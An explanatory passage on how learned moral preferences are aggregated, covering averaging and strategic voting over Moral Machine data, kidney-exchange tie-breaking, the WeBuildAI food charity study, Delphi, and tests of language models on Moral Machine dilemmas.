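With two features, a voter's weights define an arrow whose horizontal component is one weight and vertical component is the other. The difference between two options, x − z, is also an arrow. The voter prefers x to z if the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees, so only the direction of her arrow affects her choices.

If the two groups' arrows are θ degrees apart, the groups disagree on the differences that fall in two wedges of the circle, each θ degrees wide. If cases are spread evenly over all directions, the groups disagree on 2θ/360, or θ/180, of them.

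The averaged arrow lies between the groups' arrows. Let α be the minority's share of the population and δ the angle between the average and the majority's arrow. If everybody reports their weights truthfully and every arrow has a length of 1, then

tan δ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The car sides with the minority in δ/180 of all cases, which is δ/θ of the disputed cases.

For a minority of one third at 120 degrees from the majority, tan δ is 0.289/0.5 = 0.577, so δ is 30 degrees and the minority wins 30/120 = 25% of disputes. At 60 degrees, tan δ is 0.289/0.833 = 0.346, so δ is 19.1 degrees and the minority wins 19.1/60, or about 32%.

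| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Turn of the average towards the minority | Disputes won by a one-third minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 19° | 32% |
| 90° | 50% | 27° | 30% |
| 120° | 67% | 30° | 25% |
| 150° | 83% | 24° | 16% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its one-third share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. A minority that mostly agrees with the majority wins nearly a third of their few disputes, and one that disagrees about everything wins none.

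This looks less like tyranny beside an ordinary vote. If the same people voted on each case separately, the two-thirds majority would win every dispute at every angle. Truthful averaging lets the minority win some disputes, though fewer than a proportional rule would.

The result also depends on all arrows having the same length. Noothigattu and colleagues did not describe equalizing the lengths, and in their model people who answer more consistently have longer arrows. In the 120-degree case, the minority would win half of the disputes if its arrows were twice as long as the majority's, but only 12% if they were half as long. So averaging can give a minority too little influence or too much, as in the earlier example where one voter outweighed two.

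The assumption of evenly spread cases matters just as much. Suppose both groups give each person saved a weight of 0.8, but for each young person the majority adds 0.6 and the one-third minority subtracts 0.6. The averaged model then adds 0.2. The arrows are 74 degrees apart, so with evenly spread cases the minority would win 31% of disputes. But in the Moral Machine's age dilemmas, where both sides have the same number of people, the groups would disagree every time and the averaged model would always save the young. The minority can prevail only when saving the young means saving fewer people. For example, if two young people face three old ones, the majority would save the young, but the averaged model saves the old.

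Feffer and colleagues did not estimate any angles from the Moral Machine data. All nine preferences had the same direction in every demographic subgroup that Awad and colleagues compared, so the angle between men's and women's preferences, for example, is probably not large. The angle may be much larger between people who share an unusual opinion, such as that the old should be spared before the young, and everyone else.

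### When voters exaggerate

Averaging gives different results if people know that their answers will guide cars and report whatever weights serve them best. Feffer and colleagues treat this as a game in which each group may report any arrow of length 1 and wants to win as many disputes as possible. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports in which neither group can gain by changing its own.

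If the majority is honest, the one-third minority at 60 degrees can report an arrow at 120 degrees instead. This moves the average to 30 degrees from the majority's direction and raises the share of disputes the minority wins from 32% to 50%. The majority can respond by tilting its own report the other way. The two groups settle when the minority reports 90 degrees and the majority reports −30. The average then points in the majority's true direction, and the minority wins none of the disputes. If the minority went back to reporting honestly, the average would move even further from the minority's direction.

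The majority can always find a report that cancels the minority's in this way, so it wins every dispute in any equilibrium. However, an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is smaller than

180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α))

For a minority of one third, the limit is 150 degrees. Beyond that, the minority can always do better by pulling the average round from the other side. The majority then has to tilt the opposite way, and the reports never settle.

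Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the groups don't need to conspire, because individuals would act in the same way if they knew the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. But Moral Machine users knew neither, and they answered dilemmas instead of reporting weights. The strategic result is therefore a warning about a future system whose users know what is at stake, and it is little evidence about the answers already collected.

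### Medians, lotteries and separate models

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. One version takes the middle value of each weight separately, and no individual can gain by misreporting their weights, though a group acting together sometimes can. With weights of −1, −1 and 3, the median is −1, so the third voter no longer overrules the other two. But if more than half of the voters have identical weights, the median equals their weights. Feffer and colleagues therefore consider the median arguably worse for minorities than averaging, since the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

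Fitting one model to everybody's pooled answers can also produce a ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) requires that if every voter ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should do so too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that a fitted linear model can fail this test because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. The model may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit others that are more numerous or involve larger differences. Averaging the voters' individual models avoids this, because if every voter's weights favour an option, so does their average. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that fitted linear models also respect unanimity when the comparisons point evenly in all directions and have equal lengths. The Moral Machine's dilemmas,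 which centre on six dimensions, do not meet that condition.

The simplest way to give a minority its exact share is to pick a voter at random and do what that voter wants. A one-third minority then wins one third of disputes on average, whatever the angle, and nobody has a reason to lie. This method is called random dictatorship. Economists have long found it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person picked.

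In the dilemmas that Agrawal and colleagues examined, between 11% and 26% of answers were to kill several people to save the same number of pets. Some of these answers were probably careless clicks, which a vote or an average would have outweighed. A car that instead followed one randomly chosen answer each time would kill the people in about 11% to 26% of such crashes.

A lottery over voters also requires a model of each voter. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that pooled comparisons are not enough to run one. For example, if half of the voters rank three options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but A is the favourite of half the voters in the first case and of none in the second. The paper's method works out which group sizes are compatible with the comparisons and guarantees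 each group's favourite a probability in some proportion to the group's size. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, but it still chooses the outcome by lottery.

Another option is to keep the groups separate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes methods that sort people by demographics or by their answers and train a model for each cluster. This suits a chatbot, which can give different users different answers. But in a crash, the passenger and the pedestrian may belong to different groups, and somebody has to decide whose model applies. Letting the car's owner choose would subject the pedestrian to a rule she had no say in.

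Even with separate models, averaging can still override a minority within each group. More groups would help, but a few models can represent many people only so well. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to replace a large set of rankings with a small one, and could guarantee one natural kind of proportionality only when voters' preferences have a special structure, such as when each voter has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

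### Taking turns

A minority could instead win some decisions outright and lose others. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Chandak, Goel and Peters study rules for a long series of decisions by the same voters, who approve one or more options in each round. Roughly, a group of α% of the voters that agrees in every round should approve at least α% of the decisions.

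One such rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives every voter the same budget of imaginary money. The supporters of the winning option split its price, and the rule picks the option that costs each supporter least. Suppose nine voters, each with a budget of 1, face nine identical dilemmas, and each decision costs 1. Six voters always want to save the young, and three always want to save the old. Saving the young costs each of the six supporters 1/6, so they win the first six rounds and run out of money. The other three then win the last three rounds, each paying 1/3 per round.

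Chandak and colleagues tried seven rules on the Moral Machine data. They treated 197 countries as voters and trained a model on each country's answers, plus a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. In each of 100 rounds, each country's model approved only its top-ranked outcome out of 100.

| Rule | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | The option with the most approvals wins each round |
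| Round robin | Countries take turns to decide |
| Sequential Phragmén | Spreads influence evenly, without knowing how many rounds will follow |
| Method of Equal Shares | Voters spend equal budgets, set by the number of rounds |
| Proportional approval voting | Considers all rounds together, and counts each further win for the same voter for less |
| Perpetual quota | Tries to bring each voter's wins close to a quota |
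| Perpetual consensus | Resembles Sequential Phragmén, but enforces equal influence more strictly |

Approval voting and the combined model made the same decision in 84% of rounds. The last five rules in the table agreed with them less often and spread satisfaction much more evenly. The country at the 25th percentile of satisfaction also approved of more decisions under these five rules. Like approval voting, the combined model mostly followed the most popular view, so training it on equal numbers of answers from each country did not give the countries proportional influence.

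The experiment probably exaggerates how much the choice of rule matters in ordinary cases. Chandak and colleagues drew the outcomes from the 500, out of 240,000, on which the country models differed most, because the models differed little on randomly chosen ones. They also counted a country as dissatisfied if the car picked that country's second choice out of 100 options, whereas a real car would usually have only a few.

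It is also unclear whose influence the experiment equalises. Every country had one vote, whatever its population, and each country's model combined its citizens' differing judgements. A country needed only a little over 100 samples to be included. If a sample is one answer, eight users could have supplied nearly all of that minimum. Chandak and colleagues call the experiment small and say it does not show that such models are fit for use.

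Voters can also manipulate proportional rules. Under the Method of Equal Shares, a voter who pretends not to support an option that will win anyway keeps her money for later rounds. Chandak and colleagues show that, in their setting, every proportional rule sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting.

### Is a proportional share the right aim?

Taking turns makes sense when a loss in one decision can be made up in another. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a university department, where a fifth of the staff might choose one in five new colleagues. But a person who dies in a crash decided by the minority isn't compensated when the majority decides the next case, and in the example of nine voters, whether an old person lives depends on whether the crash is the sixth or the seventh. A lottery has the same fault. Averaging at least produces one rule that treats identical crashes alike,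 and the minority gets its way in certain kinds of case rather than at certain times.

A majority decision also treats identical crashes alike, and it disappoints fewer people. If a group of two thirds and a group of one third disagree every time, majority decisions satisfy 67% of voters in each case, whereas taking turns in proportion to group size satisfies an average of 56% (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). The same people may lose every time, which is the usual objection to majority decisions. It would be a strong one if voters were dividing benefits among themselves, but in most crashes they are judging what should happen to strangers, so losing the vote does not in itself put anyone in more danger.

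The objection becomes strong again when the outvoted people are also the people at risk. If old people want cars to ignore age and everyone else wants cars to save the young, the majority's choice puts the minority at greater risk. A proportional rule would not help much, because it would give old people influence in proportion to their share of the voters, and few Moral Machine users were old.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this choice to the older dispute over whether to add up everyone's welfare, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed, or to protect minorities from harm, for which it cites the philosopher John Rawls. A rule that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible would protect minorities the most. In the two-group model, it would set the car's weights halfway between the groups, so even a minority of 1% would win half of all disputes.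 It would protect a small group with cruel opinions as strongly as a small group whose lives were at stake.

Fixed rights avoid this because they protect possible victims regardless of how many voters are on their side. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that AI developers should put a non-negotiable floor ahead of representing people's preferences, and accepts that this excludes many preferences people actually have. For a self-driving car, the floor might forbid choosing victims by sex or social status, and voters' models would decide only the remaining cases.

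Somebody still has to decide which limits the floor sets. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report who sets these limits and whether they suppress some populations' views more than others'. It adds that in high-stakes settings the limits may need public participation or institutional backing. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula would be enough, and want people with conflicting values to have a way to debate those values.

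For sex, the floor would overrule few people, since nearly everyone given the option of equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's study chose it. Age is harder because their results conflict with the answers Moral Machine users gave with sliders. A right not to be sacrificed for being old would therefore need a justification that doesn't depend on which survey is correct.

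## Trials in kidney exchange and food donation

People allocate donated kidneys and surplus food every day, and they have time to check a recommendation before acting on it. Two teams have tried to use learned preferences for these decisions. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used online workers' judgements in a simulated kidney exchange. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building an algorithm with the staff, donors, recipients and volunteers of a food charity, then tested it on records of past donations. Neither paper reports routine use of its algorithm.

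### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. A swap usually involves at most four pairs, because surgeons have to perform all the transplants at once so that no donor can back out. Exchanges in several countries use algorithms to find the best combination of swaps.

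Ties are common in kidney exchange. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so one type B patient has to wait. A standard algorithm chooses between the two type B patients arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use people's moral judgements to break such ties instead.

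The researchers first asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk which attributes of a patient should and should not count. Workers named age 80 times as something that should count, although the survey had given age as its example. They named health-related behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and having dependents 18 times. The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each two possible values, which made eight types of patient. Another 289 workers then chose between the two types in each of the 28 possible pairs.

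| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
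| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people choose patient i over patient j is

P = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the patients' scores. This is the logistic choice rule in another form, with the logarithm of the score as the utility. The model predicts that 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%, would choose the first type of patient over the second.

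Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version with one weight per attribute. The published table seems to list this version's scores in the wrong rows, because the effects of drinking and cancer combine correctly only if the scores belong to different patients from those shown. With the rows corrected, this version ranks the eight types in the same order.

### Why 90% does not mean nine times as valuable

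If people choose one patient over another 90% of the time, the formula gives the first a score nine times as high. This ratio only measures how predictable their choice is, so it doesn't mean that people value her life nine times as much.

Suppose a transplant would give one patient 11 more years of life and another 10, and the two are otherwise alike. If 90% of people chose the first patient, her score would be nine times as high, though the same people might consider her transplant only about 10% more valuable. To find out whether people think one patient is worth nine others, researchers would have to ask them how many other patients they would leave without a kidney so that she could have one.

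Freedman and colleagues never asked people to compare groups of different sizes, so they use the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. A high-scoring patient therefore can never take the place of two others in a day's matching.

The size of the scores can still affect how a tie is broken. If one solution saves one patient of the most favoured type and one of the least favoured, and another saves two of the second most favoured type, the first wins by 1.003 to 0.472. With evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993, the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993. Freedman and colleagues tried the evenly spaced scores in their simulations and found hardly any difference in who received a match, so the order of the types mattered far more than the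 exact numbers.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, and assumed that half of all proposed transplants would fall through. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every type. With the scores as tie-breakers, the overall figure was the same, but the most favoured patients were matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The scores only broke ties, but new ties kept arising and the same kinds of patient kept losing them.

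Almost all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms. Freedman and colleagues regard the study as a demonstration of the method and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should help set any weights that hospitals use.

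### Building models with a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as shelters and food pantries, and volunteers deliver the food. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The non-profit wanted to spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance this against longer drives for volunteers.

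Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. The participants were the three employees who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

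Each participant began with 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. The researchers learned weights from these answers with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and colleagues had used for the Moral Machine. Participants then wrote their own scoring rule by assigning points to each factor. While doing so, one volunteer realised that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models.

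In the final check, participants answered 50 new questions. The researchers showed them both models without saying which was which, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten felt the learned model represented their beliefs better and five preferred their own rule.

For the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted an average of about 83% of the new answers, and the participants' own rules predicted an average of 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94% and was at least 90% for seven participants. For one volunteer, the learned model did little better than chance, while her own rule predicted 80% of her answers. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He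 thought a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

Noothigattu and colleagues did not test their models in this way against new answers from the same voters, and Moral Machine users could not reject the models used to vote on their behalf.

The way participants built a model also affected the values it contained. Answering comparison questions made one employee think about daily operations, so the model learned from her answers gave more weight to travel time. The rule she wrote gave more weight to income and poverty. She chose the learned model because it was closer to what mattered in practice, but described the written rule as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking.

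### The vote and its results

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. When Lee and colleagues asked participants about influence, all but one thought it should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The models in each group share its votes equally, so an employee's model has about 15 votes in 100 and a donor's has fewer than two. The dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked organisations and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice.

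The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
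| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The stakeholders' values probably do not explain the more even distribution. Picking eligible recipients at random lowered the Gini index to 32, further than the algorithm did. The dispatchers had tended to choose organisations they remembered from recent donations, and almost any procedure that considers every organisation would correct this. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the models made a difference, because neither the dispatchers nor the random procedure favoured those areas.

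The simulation left out the dispatcher's final choice, and it could not show whether the organisations would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have agreed to drive. Lee and colleagues said their next step was a field trial.

In interviews, all participants said involving several groups made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy. Eight became more sympathetic towards the charity, some because they had found the decisions hard themselves. However, one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her.

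The interviews had no comparison group, and the participants had spent hours with the researchers. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. The interviews are therefore evidence about how it feels to help build such a system. Organisations that only receive its decisions may react differently.

### What people say about their own judgements

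For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, who explained their reasoning as they chose which patient should receive a kidney. Two of the comparisons came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues in which people often reversed their own choices. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

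Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a single weight cannot express. For example, one person cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Suppose a model learns from this person's other choices that having one dependent rather than none adds 0.8 to a patient's utility. It will add another 0.8 for a second dependent and predict a 69% chance of choosing a patient with two over a patient with one, although the person is indifferent. Some interviewees counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, but the interviewers may have influenced this threshold by telling them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

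The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants thought that a patient's children mattered only if they were young, and others considered a second feature only when the patients were close on the first. Participants also valued the same feature for different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, while others thought that whoever had waited longest deserved to go first. These two groups might agree about most patients but disagree about one who had waited ten years in stable health.

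Four participants changed their minds about a feature during their interviews, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models leave out important parts of moral reasoning. The interviews support this, but people's accounts of their own thinking are not always reliable. Many participants said their own method was closest to adding up weights, but they could give only relative weights and often confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

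A richer model also needs more data. Several of the food charity's stakeholders favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a single weight for size cannot capture. But when Lee and colleagues added squared terms to allow for this, the models predicted slightly less accurately, probably because there were too few answers to estimate the extra weights. The kidney survey could not have detected thresholds, since every attribute had only two values. So a linear model may be the best predictor a short questionnaire can provide, even if hardly anyone thinks that way.

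Thirteen of the interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and considerable human oversight. One liked that a computer could "do the cold math" and spare people guilt about the decision. Others feared that it would lack empathy. Nearly all the food charity's participants were similarly glad that a dispatcher would make the final decision.

### Informed stakeholders and anonymous web users

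The online workers in the kidney study took an average of seven minutes to read the instructions and make 28 choices. The fastest took a minute and a half, or about three seconds a choice. Participants in the food study attended sessions of an hour or more and could correct their models. They also knew the service, whereas many online workers probably knew little about the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Mistaken medical beliefs may partly explain the low scores of patients with that condition.

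Expertise helps less with questions of value. Freedman and colleagues note that medical training does not seem especially useful for deciding how much a patient's small children should count. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists gave priority to patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. They also cite a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured different policies for allocating organs. The choice of voters can therefore change the result. Neither trial put the same questions to both kinds of participant, so we cannot tell how much of the difference would come from knowledge.

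Stakeholders also have interests of their own. Lee and colleagues think manipulation is practically impossible because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This isn't entirely convincing, because an organisation's characteristics change little between donations. One participant worked at a food pantry in an area with a 53% poverty rate, and a heavy weight on poverty would benefit that pantry almost every time. With only three votes in 100, a single pantry could not change much, but several with the same interest might. Most online workers have nothing to gain from their answers, which is an advantage but also gives them less reason to think hard.

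## Language models as predictors of moral judgement

The models of kidney patients and food donations could weigh only the features that researchers had listed. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take in any situation described in words. It is a neural network with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its developers set these by training it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and they usually train it further on ratings of its answers.

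Kim and colleagues fitted their 18 weights to the choices of particular respondents, but nobody fits a general-purpose language model to moral choices in this way. It learns about right and wrong mostly from what people write, which may differ from what they would choose, and nobody can say whose views its training text reflects or in what proportions. It also has no weight for "child" that researchers could look up, so they have to question it as they would a survey respondent to find out how much age affects its answers.

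### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, one of the early language models trained directly on moral judgements. The team took a model with 11 billion parameters and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements that crowdworkers had made about everyday situations. Delphi answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

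Delphi's answers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of held-out examples. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compare this with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, two of OpenAI's general-purpose models. They conclude that developers have to teach a system explicitly if they want it to predict moral judgements.

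The comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on labels from the same collection. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8%, above GPT-4's, when its prompt included some labelled examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data. Much of the gap may therefore arise because Delphi had learned how these crowdworkers phrase and grade things, which a system can learn from a few examples.

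The public could try Delphi online and sent it over four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. Another of its answers was that it is okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users also had to accept terms.

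*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes several of Delphi's failures that Jiang and colleagues had documented. Delphi called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel but accepted it "if others don't see it", and it accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". Delphi could score 92.8% and still give such answers because the held-out examples came from the same sources as the training data, and few crowdworkers had been asked whether creating jobs could justify genocide.

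Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole task. They note that much of the data came from Reddit and that many of the labels aren't moral judgements. For example, Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than immoral. Their main objection is that an average of people's opinions at one moment cannot replace ethics, which people work out through debate and dissent. They add that a system that gives moral verdicts is prescriptive, however its makers describe it.

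Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive and that they don't endorse the judgements it learned from. They model their method on a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher collects many people's judgements of particular cases and looks for the patterns behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those judgements where they are prejudiced. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and say that Delphi covers only the first part, finding patterns in people's judgements.

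The reply answers part of the objection. "Most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong" describes people's opinions, and nobody is obliged to follow it. But Delphi's output is "it's wrong", and users cannot see that this judgement is based on the opinions of crowdworkers, who were mostly white, educated Americans. The journal version is more careful. Its summary describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, whereas the earlier summary described it as reasoning about ethical judgements.

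### Giving the Moral Machine to a language model

Delphi learned mainly from uncontroversial cases. To see how general-purpose models handle contested ones, researchers have given them the Moral Machine's dilemmas as text. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52. These included versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and Meta's Llama 2 to 3.3.

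A program generates dilemmas along the survey's nine attributes and describes the two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2". The language model must pick one. Most models answered 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas, and o1 answered 5,000 because it was expensive to run. From the answers, the researchers calculated nine AMCEs for each model, just as Awad and colleagues had done for people. They then measured how far each model was from the human average:

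D = √((a₁ − h₁)² + (a₂ − h₂)² + … + (a₉ − h₉)²)

where the a's are the model's AMCEs and the h's are the human ones. A model with the same nine AMCEs as the pooled human answers has a distance of zero.

The distance needs a point of comparison, and random answers provide one. A model that tossed a coin for every dilemma would have nine AMCEs of about zero, so its distance would be the square root of the sum of the squared human values. With the rounded human figures in the article, this comes to between 1.1 and 1.2. (The article gives slightly different human values in different places.)

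The next table shows four of the nine AMCEs. The distances come from the preprint by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), which reports them for each family of models.

| Tendency to spare | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rather than pets | 0.6 | Above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Females rather than males | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The fit rather than the large | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | About −0.5 | 0 |
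| Pedestrians rather than passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Distance from people | 0 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

GPT-4's choices came closest to people's. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-source ones, so the typical open-source model's choices were no closer to people's than random choices would be. Two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 were much further away, at about 2.0, partly because they tended to save the smaller group.

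Most of GPT-4's distance from the human values comes from stronger preferences in the same direction. Its AMCEs for species, number, sex and legality were each about 0.3 above the human values, and its AMCE for pedestrians was 0.4 above. Fitness was the only attribute on which it clearly reversed the human preference. These six differences together give a distance of 0.78, and fitness accounts for only about a seventh of the squared distance.

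Takemoto concluded from the first four models that language models may make more uncompromising decisions than people. But the human figures are averages over people who disagree. If 80% of people always save the larger group and 20% always save the smaller one, everyone is completely uncompromising, yet the AMCE for number is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A language model with an AMCE of 0.9 would be more flexible than any of these people, but it would look more extreme because the researchers are comparing a single respondent with the average of a group.

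Updates moved the models in no consistent direction, so results for one version do not reliably predict results for the next. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a distance of 0.8, and its successor, Llama 3.1, had 1.6. An update to Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its AMCE for pedestrians from −0.7 to 0.7, so it went from sparing pedestrians about 15% of the time to about 85%.

### Distance and size

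Model size predicted the distance better than recency did. Among the open-source models, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found a rank correlation of −0.54 between the number of parameters and the distance. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 configurations, each a particular model in a particular mode, such as with or without written reasoning before the answer. The configurations had between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters and included several versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, as well as GPT and Claude models.

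The distance fell roughly as a power of the size S:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10) = 0.79, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance takes 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand, times as many parameters.

Takemoto also fitted a version that allows for differences between model families. Its exponent is −0.096, and its published coefficients imply the following typical distances.

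| Parameters | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 |
| 10 billion | 1.11 |
| 100 billion | 0.89 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 |

A typical model needs about 10 billion parameters to match the human average as closely as random choice does. Below that size, adding parameters mainly removes preferences that people don't share. Only larger models come closer to the human average than random choice does.

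Size and distance are related, but only loosely, with size accounting for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance (R² = 0.50). The evidence for a power law in particular is slight, because a logarithmic curve had an R² of 0.47. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first measures how well the curve predicts the logarithm of the distance and the second how well it predicts the distance itself.

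OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so Takemoto took estimates of the proprietary models' sizes from a paper about detecting errors in medical texts. Random errors in these estimates would probably make the fitted line somewhat flatter than the true relationship, while systematic errors could tilt it in either direction.

Models that reason in writing before they answer were closer to the human average, mainly when they were small. According to the coefficients, reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and makes almost no difference at 1,000 billion. Release date had no detectable effect once Takemoto accounted for size. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, so a trend would have had little time to appear.

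### Closer to the average, but better?

Takemoto describes the falling distance as an improvement in "moral judgment capabilities" and recommends larger models where ethical failures would have serious consequences, but also says that the distance is relative to a mostly Western set of preferences, not a universal moral standard. These statements are hard to reconcile, because getting closer to the human average isn't in itself an improvement if that average isn't a standard of good judgement.

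The average comes from self-selected volunteers and gives more weight to countries with more visitors. A model can match it perfectly without matching any country. Suppose two countries contribute equally, and their AMCEs for age are 0.7 and 0.3. A model with an AMCE of 0.5 is at zero distance from the pooled answers and 0.2 away from each country. If the countries differed this much on all nine attributes, a perfect model of either one would be √(9 × 0.2²) = 0.6 away from the average. The best version of GPT-4 is also 0.6 away, so the two models would score the same.

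The measure also penalises equal treatment. A model that ignored sex, fitness and social status but agreed with people on everything else would have a distance of √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.37. Training it to reduce this distance would teach it to favour executives over homeless people. Yet when Bigman and Gray allowed people to choose equal treatment, most did so for these three attributes.

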